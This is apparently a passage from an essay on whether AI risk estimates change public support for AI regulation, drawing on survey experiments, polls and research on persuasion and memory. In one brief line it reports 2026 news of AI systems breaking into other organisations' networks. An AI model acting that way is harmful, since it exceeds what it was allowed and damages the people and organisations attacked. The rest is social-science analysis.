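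### How small an effect to expect

Suppose some information raises people's estimates of the risk by 6 percentage points, and each 10-point increase is associated with 0.1 standard deviations more support for a measure. The expected effect on support is then 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06 standard deviations. For a measure that half the public favours, that is 3 percentage points. Detecting an effect of this size takes about 4,400 people per group (15.7 / 0.06²). An experiment with 700 per group, the minimum that Haaland and colleagues recommend, would fail to detect it about 80% of the time.

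A six-point shift is a generous assumption. The Harvard audience moved about that far after Soares's talk and the discussion that followed. The short arguments in AI Impacts' largest poll raised estimates by only 1.3 points. With a shift that small and the other assumptions unchanged, an experiment would need more than 90,000 people per group to detect the effect on support.

The other assumption, that support rises by 0.1 standard deviations per 10 points of perceived risk, can be roughly checked against a survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 Americans from mid-2023. It measured perceived risk by agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. After adjusting for trust and demographics, people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations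 more supportive of slowing AI down and 0.59 more supportive of banning some advanced AI. If one standard deviation of perceived risk equals 26 percentage points, the spread among AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, then a 10-point difference corresponds to about 0.19 standard deviations of support for slowing AI down.

That figure is probably too high to use as a causal effect. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. Someone who dislikes AI may call it dangerous and want to ban it without either opinion causing the other. In Golin and Rauh's experiment on automation, the causal effect on preferred taxes appeared to be about a third of the effect implied by the survey correlation, assuming a learning weight of 0.3. Reducing the figure here by the same proportion gives 0.06 standard deviations per 10 points. A study of the 6-point change would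 then need about 11,000 people per group, compared with 1,200 if the whole correlation were causal.

Most experiments on AI attitudes have had a few hundred people per group, so they would usually fail to detect a modest effect of beliefs on support.

### Immigration, inequality and climate

Larger experiments on other subjects show the same gap between belief and support for policy. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) told Americans the true size of the country's immigrant population, which most people overestimate. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave about half of some 4,000 Americans personalised information on income inequality and taxes.

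| | Effect on beliefs | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | Estimated immigrant share: down 6 to 11 points | Preferred level of immigration: no consistent change |
| Kuziemko and colleagues | Inequality is a very serious problem: up 10 points | Raise taxes on millionaires: up 5 points |
| | Inequality has grown since 1980: up 12 points | Raise the minimum wage: up 3 points |
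| | | Raise the estate tax: up 36 points |

The immigration result comes from seven experiments over 11 years. Sides, writing for Good Authority, reports that in one experiment people's estimates fell by 6 points if they only saw the correct figure and by 11 points if they guessed first. Neither group became reliably more favourable to immigration.

An earlier draft by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) shows how misleading any one of these experiments could have been. It covers four of them and uses a five-point scale on which higher scores mean wanting less immigration. Correct information raised the score by 0.24 in 2006, lowered it by 0.29 in 2008 and raised it by 0.23 in one of two surveys in 2010, and all three results were at or near statistical significance. The effect was 0.04 in the other 2010 survey, and a non-significant 0.10 in the two 2010 surveys together. The 2008 experiment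 alone would have suggested that correct information reduces opposition to immigration, and the 2006 experiment alone would have suggested that it increases opposition.

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people's attitudes cause their wrong estimates. A person who dislikes immigration gives a high figure because it fits that dislike, so correcting the figure doesn't change the dislike. The same could happen with AI. Someone who resents technology companies might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% to express that resentment, accept a correction to 5%, and still want the companies regulated.

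*Does information change attitudes towards immigrants* concludes that correcting beliefs about immigrants' characteristics is more promising than correcting beliefs about their number. However, in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected Americans' beliefs about one such characteristic, how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again found a muted effect. In their subtitle, they attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", meaning that people who lose one reason for a view find another.

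Kuziemko and colleagues compared effects on beliefs and policy views by dividing each effect by the gap between liberals and conservatives. The information had an effect equal to 36% of that gap on whether people saw inequality as a very serious problem, but only about 10% on views about the minimum wage and taxes on the rich. It had no significant effect on support for food stamps. Treated participants were more likely to abandon the survey, but the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the main results.

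The estate tax was the big exception. Support for raising it went from 17% to about 53%, an effect twice the size of the political gap. Most people had badly overestimated how many estates pay the tax, and they learned from the survey how few do. This fact was about the policy itself, while the others were mostly about the problem the policies are meant to solve. Tone also helped, since a drier version of the same information raised support only about half as much.

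A message about scientific consensus has to change a reader's mind in even more steps before it affects her support for a policy. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger et al., 2024) examined one such message. After learning that scientists agree, a reader still has to become more convinced of what they agree on, more worried about it, and more supportive of some measure against it. If a message moved her view of the consensus by 0.5 standard deviations and each of the three later steps passed on 30% of the change (invented figures), her support would rise by 0.014 standard deviations. A headline about how many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction would have to go through the same steps to change support for a safety measure.

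### Doubt about the measure and distrust of its enforcer

In a poll of 2,064 American adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that two thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure that AI is used appropriately. Some may expect no policy at all, and others may expect a policy that fails. Either belief would weaken the link between a risk estimate and support for a rule.

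Distrust of the enforcer can do the same. Kuziemko and colleagues tested this directly for poverty. They asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, which lowered trust in government without significantly changing views about how much poverty or inequality there is. Support then fell for every poverty programme they measured except the minimum wage, which employers pay.

The main treatment had itself reduced the share of people who trusted government from about 16% to 13%. People who learned how much inequality had grown seem to have partly blamed politicians for letting it happen. A report that gives a very high estimate of the risk from AI could also reduce trust in the regulator while making the case for regulation.

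For AI, the evidence on trust is correlational and rather mixed. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing AI (by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust) and of bans (0.12), while people who trusted AI more were less supportive of both. But the link with trust in government appears only after adjusting for trust in companies and in AI. People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and without the adjustment they were no more supportive of slowing or banning AI than anyone else.

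The measure of government trust also mixes trust with doubt about effectiveness. Two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link with support shrank to 0.08 for both policies. Perhaps belief in the government's ability matters as much as trust in its motives. But an average of three answers is also less noisy than a single answer, and that alone would make the link look stronger.

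People who want AI regulated may still reject the proposed regulator. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI. Asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. If a bill gave the job to any one of them, most voters would have preferred someone else. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI.

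### Costs and values

People who expect large benefits from AI see more to lose from a safety rule. In a survey described by Social Europe (2026), 24,493 people in 11 countries said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when they did, and lowest when AI also created new jobs. The harm to displaced workers was the same in each scenario, so respondents seem to have been weighing the benefits that a strict rule would give up.

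Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, set safety against innovation in an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two proposals whose features a computer has picked at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

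| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who writes the rules | Governments | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the proposals' features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

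A proposal's purpose mattered most. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety, an effect about four times as large as those of the other two features. People slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety appeared in all three areas of use and in every country, though it was not statistically significant in China.

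Despite safety's 12-point lead, people often chose innovation. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so those choices don't measure a preference between safety and innovation. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%. The same respondents gave an average of 5.28 out of 7 when asked whether AI requires regulation, so people can evidently want AI regulated and also want the regulation to promote it.

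People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable preferred safety by a wider margin. This fits the idea that a higher risk estimate raises support for safety rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg randomised only the rules, not people's views of the risk. The worried and unworried people they compared also differ in other ways.

Support for a measure is also related to people's values. Respondents who favoured international cooperation in general also preferred international rules for AI. Someone who puts national sovereignty first could accept a frightening estimate and still oppose a global pause. In one survey, left-right ideology made no difference to whether people thought AI needed regulating, but in the 11-country survey it was the strongest personal predictor of how strictly they wanted to regulate workplace AI. The two surveys differed in both countries and questions, and people can agree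 that "AI requires regulation" while imagining quite different rules. Local officials from the two main US parties similarly had much the same expectations of AI but disagreed about regulation.

### Support that is already high

Much of the American public already wants more regulation of AI, so their support has little room to grow. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a survey of 1,330 adults that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March 2026. In the survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

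The answers also show that beliefs and attitudes are only loosely related. Of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. The two groups are four steps apart on the survey's scale, so each step corresponds to about 10 percentage points of support. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, news headlines about existential risk moved people about a quarter of a step on a different five-point scale. If a risk estimate moved people's outlook that much, and outlook caused the whole difference in support, support would rise by about 2.5 percentage points.

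An effect is harder to detect when support is already high. Suppose that, after seeing a risk estimate, one in ten of the people who did not support a measure come to support it. If support starts at 50%, it rises by 5 percentage points, and a study needs about 1,600 people per group to detect the change. If support starts at 78%, it rises by only 2.2 points, and the study needs about 5,500 people per group.

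The 78% comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. The institute argues for AI regulation, so it had reason to hope for a large majority. It made voters choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
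| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The wording probably raised support for the standards. Voters read that the standards would address extreme risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users. But the institute says its central questions also presented the counterargument to regulation, and the margins are wide enough that more neutral wording probably wouldn't reverse the first result. Other pollsters have also found a preference for something between unrestricted development and a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

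Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Among voters, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. Voters presumably saw much the same danger in both cases, but the second offered a less drastic way to deal with it. This 19-point difference is several times larger than the expected effect of a new risk estimate.

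Support for some measures also has less room to grow than support for others. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. A risk estimate could therefore raise support for testing by more than support for the off switch, and support for a ban or a pause by more still.

People can want AI controlled without expecting a catastrophe. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If both polls describe the same public, nearly half of Americans want this control without seeing a high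 risk of extinction. Lowering people's estimate of that risk to zero might not change what they want from the government, since 73% in the ABC News poll also saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

### The danger and what a measure would do about it

If most people already want AI regulated but many doubt that regulation will work, a risk model's estimate of what a measure achieves may influence them more than its estimate of the danger. In the invented cybercrime example, a voter who already thinks AI helps criminals would gain little from the estimate that AI adds $56m a year to the cost of cybercrime. The estimate that the safeguard saves $31m a year is more relevant to her doubt about the rule, and it would let her compare the rule with a stricter one.

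Kuziemko and colleagues came closest to testing this, again on poverty. One group of Americans did an exercise designed to make them feel what life is like for a family at the poverty line. They became more likely to call poverty a serious problem, but their views on policy hardly changed. Another group saw much of the same material and then saw what the minimum wage, food stamps and other programmes provide to such a family. Their support rose for the minimum wage and most of the programmes. The researchers suggest that people who trust the government so little need to see an example of it succeeding.

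However, a food stamp budget is much easier to believe than the estimated effect of an AI safeguard. The amount a family receives is recorded, while the $31m rests on a series of guesses. Someone who distrusts the modellers may dismiss it faster than the estimate of the danger. An honest estimate of the effect may also be small. A voter who had imagined that mandatory testing removes nearly all the risk would have reason to support it less after reading that it removes a tenth.

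The AI studies don't settle the question. Lundgren and Tallberg told people that a rule's purpose was safety but not how much safer it would make them, and the AI Policy Institute describes its options in similarly general terms. The hopeful article in the Oxford dissertation made regulation seem more effective, but its tone differed as well as its content.

Lundgren and Tallberg's design could settle it with two more features: the chance of a serious AI incident without the rule, randomly set to 2% or 10%, and the share of that chance the rule removes, randomly set to 10% or 50%. If people reason like the legislator in the formula, both numbers will matter, and the chance of an incident will matter more when the rule removes a larger share of it. If they mainly want reassurance that something can be done, the second number will account for most of the effect. Real estimates would be better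 than hypothetical ones, but few risk models yet include estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk.

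## How long a change lasts

A survey taken right after people read a risk estimate cannot show what they will think a month later, when a bill comes to a vote. Social scientists have two broad views of whether such changes last. One is that people have settled dispositions, mostly acquired by early adulthood, and drift back to them after news changes their answers for a while. A single AI risk estimate would then have little lasting effect, even if it persuaded everyone at first. The other view is that people revise their opinions when they learn something and start from the revised opinion next time, in which case one convincing report could matter for years.

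### Why people change their answers

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed from one interview to the next without any clear direction. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on these issues, including some that politicians had argued over for years, and chose answers almost at random to oblige the interviewer.

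Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague survey questions instead. A person whose opinion lies between "agree" and "strongly agree" may choose "agree" in one survey and "strongly agree" two years later without changing her mind. Achen estimated that this vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

A recent Harvard paper, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, revisits this dispute. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, the researchers found neither explanation adequate. About 23% of answers changed when people answered the same question again. Better survey design did not lower that rate, and a panel from 1948 had almost the same rate.

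Whatever the cause, this instability makes individual changes of mind hard to interpret. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people twice whether they support mandatory AI testing. Half are in favour the first time, and 23% of each side switch by chance before the second. About 115 people switch in each direction, so total support stays at 50%. If a published risk estimate also persuades 30 opponents for good, there will be about 140 new supporters in the second survey, but only about a fifth of them will have changed their minds permanently.

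Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that researchers cannot distinguish a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation with only two interviews. Studies that interview the same people at least three times suggest that nearly all the instability in their answers is random.

### A test with three interviews

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a third interview to test the two views against each other. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 4 out of 7 in one interview and at 6 in the next. If she has a settled disposition, either answer could be the unusual one, so the best guess for her third answer is the average, 5. If she has revised her view and will keep the revision, the best guess is 6, and her first answer no longer matters. In simplified form, the test estimates the weight φ in

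expected third answer = φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer

A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ of 1 fits lasting revision.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting revision.

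One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been fluctuating, about half, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because 37 people who had changed for good plus half of the other 220 would also make 147. Even 37 people would be only 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

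Gay rights were an exception, with lasting change on all six questions, in years when leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Public opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably, but few individuals changed their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift in opinion mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

People tended to keep changes that other people or institutions helped sustain, such as going to church or switching parties. Someone who joins a campaign for AI regulation after reading a risk estimate may therefore keep her new view longer than someone who only ticks a box in a survey.

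The test can miss some lasting changes because random error in the answers pulls φ toward 0.5. It also cannot detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount, as would have happened if the incidents of summer 2026 had made all Americans equally more worried about AI.

Other research suggests more change is possible in adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that ran much longer and argues that people can still adapt their attitudes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that the field has generally found low rates of lasting change in adulthood, with substantial shifts in some people.

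Attitudes to AI policy are probably less settled than attitudes to abortion or race, because many adults had hardly thought about it before chatbots became popular. Among local American officials, support for regulating AI rose by 18 points between 2022 and 2023. The effect of a risk estimate may be more likely to last while people are still forming a first opinion. On several of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including general political views, only people aged 30 or younger showed lasting change, so younger people may also be the most likely to keep a new view of AI.

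### Statistics and stories a day later

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) measured how quickly information loses its effect on beliefs. For each of three imaginary products, participants estimated the chance that a randomly selected customer review was positive. They knew that any share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting point was 50%. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $30.

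For one product, each person saw a statistic, such as 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews being positive, which should lower the estimate to about a third. For another, they saw a single review that told a story in six or seven sentences, such as a diner's complaint about stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third, they saw nothing. The next day, they estimated the chances again without seeing the information. The table gives the average results for the 985 people in the final sample.

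| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift from 50%, one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 33% |
| People who remembered the type of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had a larger effect than the story at first, but less than half the story's effect a day later. The version Graeber and colleagues published in 2024 gives almost the same rates of loss, 73% for the statistic and 32% for the story.

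At these rates, if a statistic raised people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe by 6 percentage points, 1.6 points of that increase would remain the next day (6 × 0.27). If a story raised them by the same amount, about 4 points would remain (6 × 0.67). Under the earlier assumptions about how risk estimates affect support for a measure, an experiment would need about 4,400 people per group to detect the statistic's effect on support if it measured support on the first day, and about 60,000 if it did so on the second.

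The average shift also hides large differences between people. The information lost little of its effect on those who remembered it, whether it was a statistic or a story, but most people had forgotten the statistic altogether. So if the average shift shrinks from 6 points to 1.6, about a quarter of readers probably still hold something close to their new estimate, and the rest have returned to their old one.

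Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. Statistics are easier to confuse with one another than stories, which have distinctive details. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the researchers raised the number of products from one to three to six. Estimates of AI catastrophe seem especially vulnerable to interference, because a reader may come across 5%, 10% and 25% within a few weeks, from people who define catastrophe differently.

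In a further experiment, the researchers asked some participants to imagine a typical review while they read the statistic. This made no difference to their first estimates, but more of the effect remained a day later. A full risk model gives readers something to imagine, because each scenario has an attacker, a target and a method, so they might remember its estimate longer than a bare p(doom). But they might also remember a vivid scenario and forget that the model gave it a low probability.

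The experiment probably exaggerates how fast an interested reader forgets. Apart from the prize, participants had little reason to think about imaginary products overnight. The researchers also excluded anyone who admitted writing the information down, whereas an official can look up an estimate in her files. People usually forget fastest at the beginning, so a one-day test is also too short to show what remains after a month.

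People can also forget a figure and keep the opinion they formed from it. A voter may forget whether a report put the risk at 5% or 15% but remember that it convinced her to support testing. Graeber and colleagues did not measure such attitudes. The next day, they asked people to write down whatever they remembered about each product, and only 1.5% mentioned the estimate they had given. This suggests that most people worked out a new answer instead of recalling the old one.

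Some information has much longer-lasting effects. The reassuring message about robots and jobs still had an effect at the follow-up survey, some American city staff remembered their trials' results for years, and the session on tax letters still influenced Brazilian towns more than a year later. The message about robots had a simple conclusion, and the other two cases concerned people's own work. An estimate that an official uses in her job may have similarly lasting effects.

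The jobs experiment is the clearest example of a follow-up in research on attitudes to automation and AI. The main results on the probability of catastrophe, including those from AI Impacts' polls, Field's experiment and the Harvard event, come from answers people gave soon after receiving the information. Nobody knows how much of the Harvard audience's increase in concern remained a month later. The measured rate at which the effect of a single statistic fades is a poor basis for estimating this, because the audience listened to roughly an hour of argument.

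### Public opinion in 2026

Repeated polls cover longer periods than most experiments. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But we can't tell from only two polls whether support rose before or after the summer's incidents.

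Navigator Research also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and gives four readings:

| | December 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI among the top five issues | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |

The share rose by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two. This fits a reaction to the incidents that OpenAI and other developers disclosed from July onwards and to the warnings that followed in September. But the share measures attention, and a person can think AI deserves more attention without favouring mandatory testing or a pause. Attention could still help a change last, since opinion on gay rights changed while the issue was prominent and political leaders were changing their positions, but attention could also fade when news coverage shifts to other subjects.

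YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI. The share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI had already risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to a King's College London report that To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* covered in Greek. The July incidents came after that rise, so they cannot explain it.

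In 2025, YouGov found that Americans' concern about AI ending the human race had also grown since March of that year, and that more Americans expected AI to harm society. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell over the same period.

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports on a British poll by Opinium that asked people directly about the warnings. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of them, and most of this group had only cut back. People often misjudge why they changed their behaviour, and they are more likely to give the warnings as the reason when the question mentions them. In the King's College London report, 42% already limited their use of AI deliberately, most often because of privacy and security. Some people in Opinium's poll may have decided to use AI less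 for such reasons before the warnings, then given the warnings as the cause.

### Events, leaders and numbers

LBC reports that one of the September warnings came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the leading AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. His warning followed weeks of news about AI systems breaking into other organisations' networks. If a poll found that people became more worried that month, the increase alone would not show whether they were responding to the 10% figure, an insider's alarm, the break-ins, or statements by other prominent people, such as King Charles, who spoke of AI's "existential dangers".

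If an incident becomes public while a survey is under way, researchers can compare the people who answered just before with those who answered just after. The comparison would measure the combined reaction to the incident and its news coverage. If the coverage included a risk estimate, the comparison would not show how much of the reaction was due to the estimate.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly, unlike comparing national totals, would show who changed their minds and whether they changed back. For example, support could rise by six points because 6% of people changed their minds, or because 20% moved one way and 14% the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes members of the public, whose average view of AI's importance hardly changed in the nine months to May 2026. Later rounds could show whether that changed over the summer, but not why.

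To isolate the effect of the 10% figure, researchers could randomly assign people to read Hubinger's warning with the figure, the warning without it, or nothing. If both groups of readers were equally supportive of mandatory testing a month later, and more supportive than the people who had read nothing, the warning would have had a lasting effect, but the figure would have added no detectable effect.
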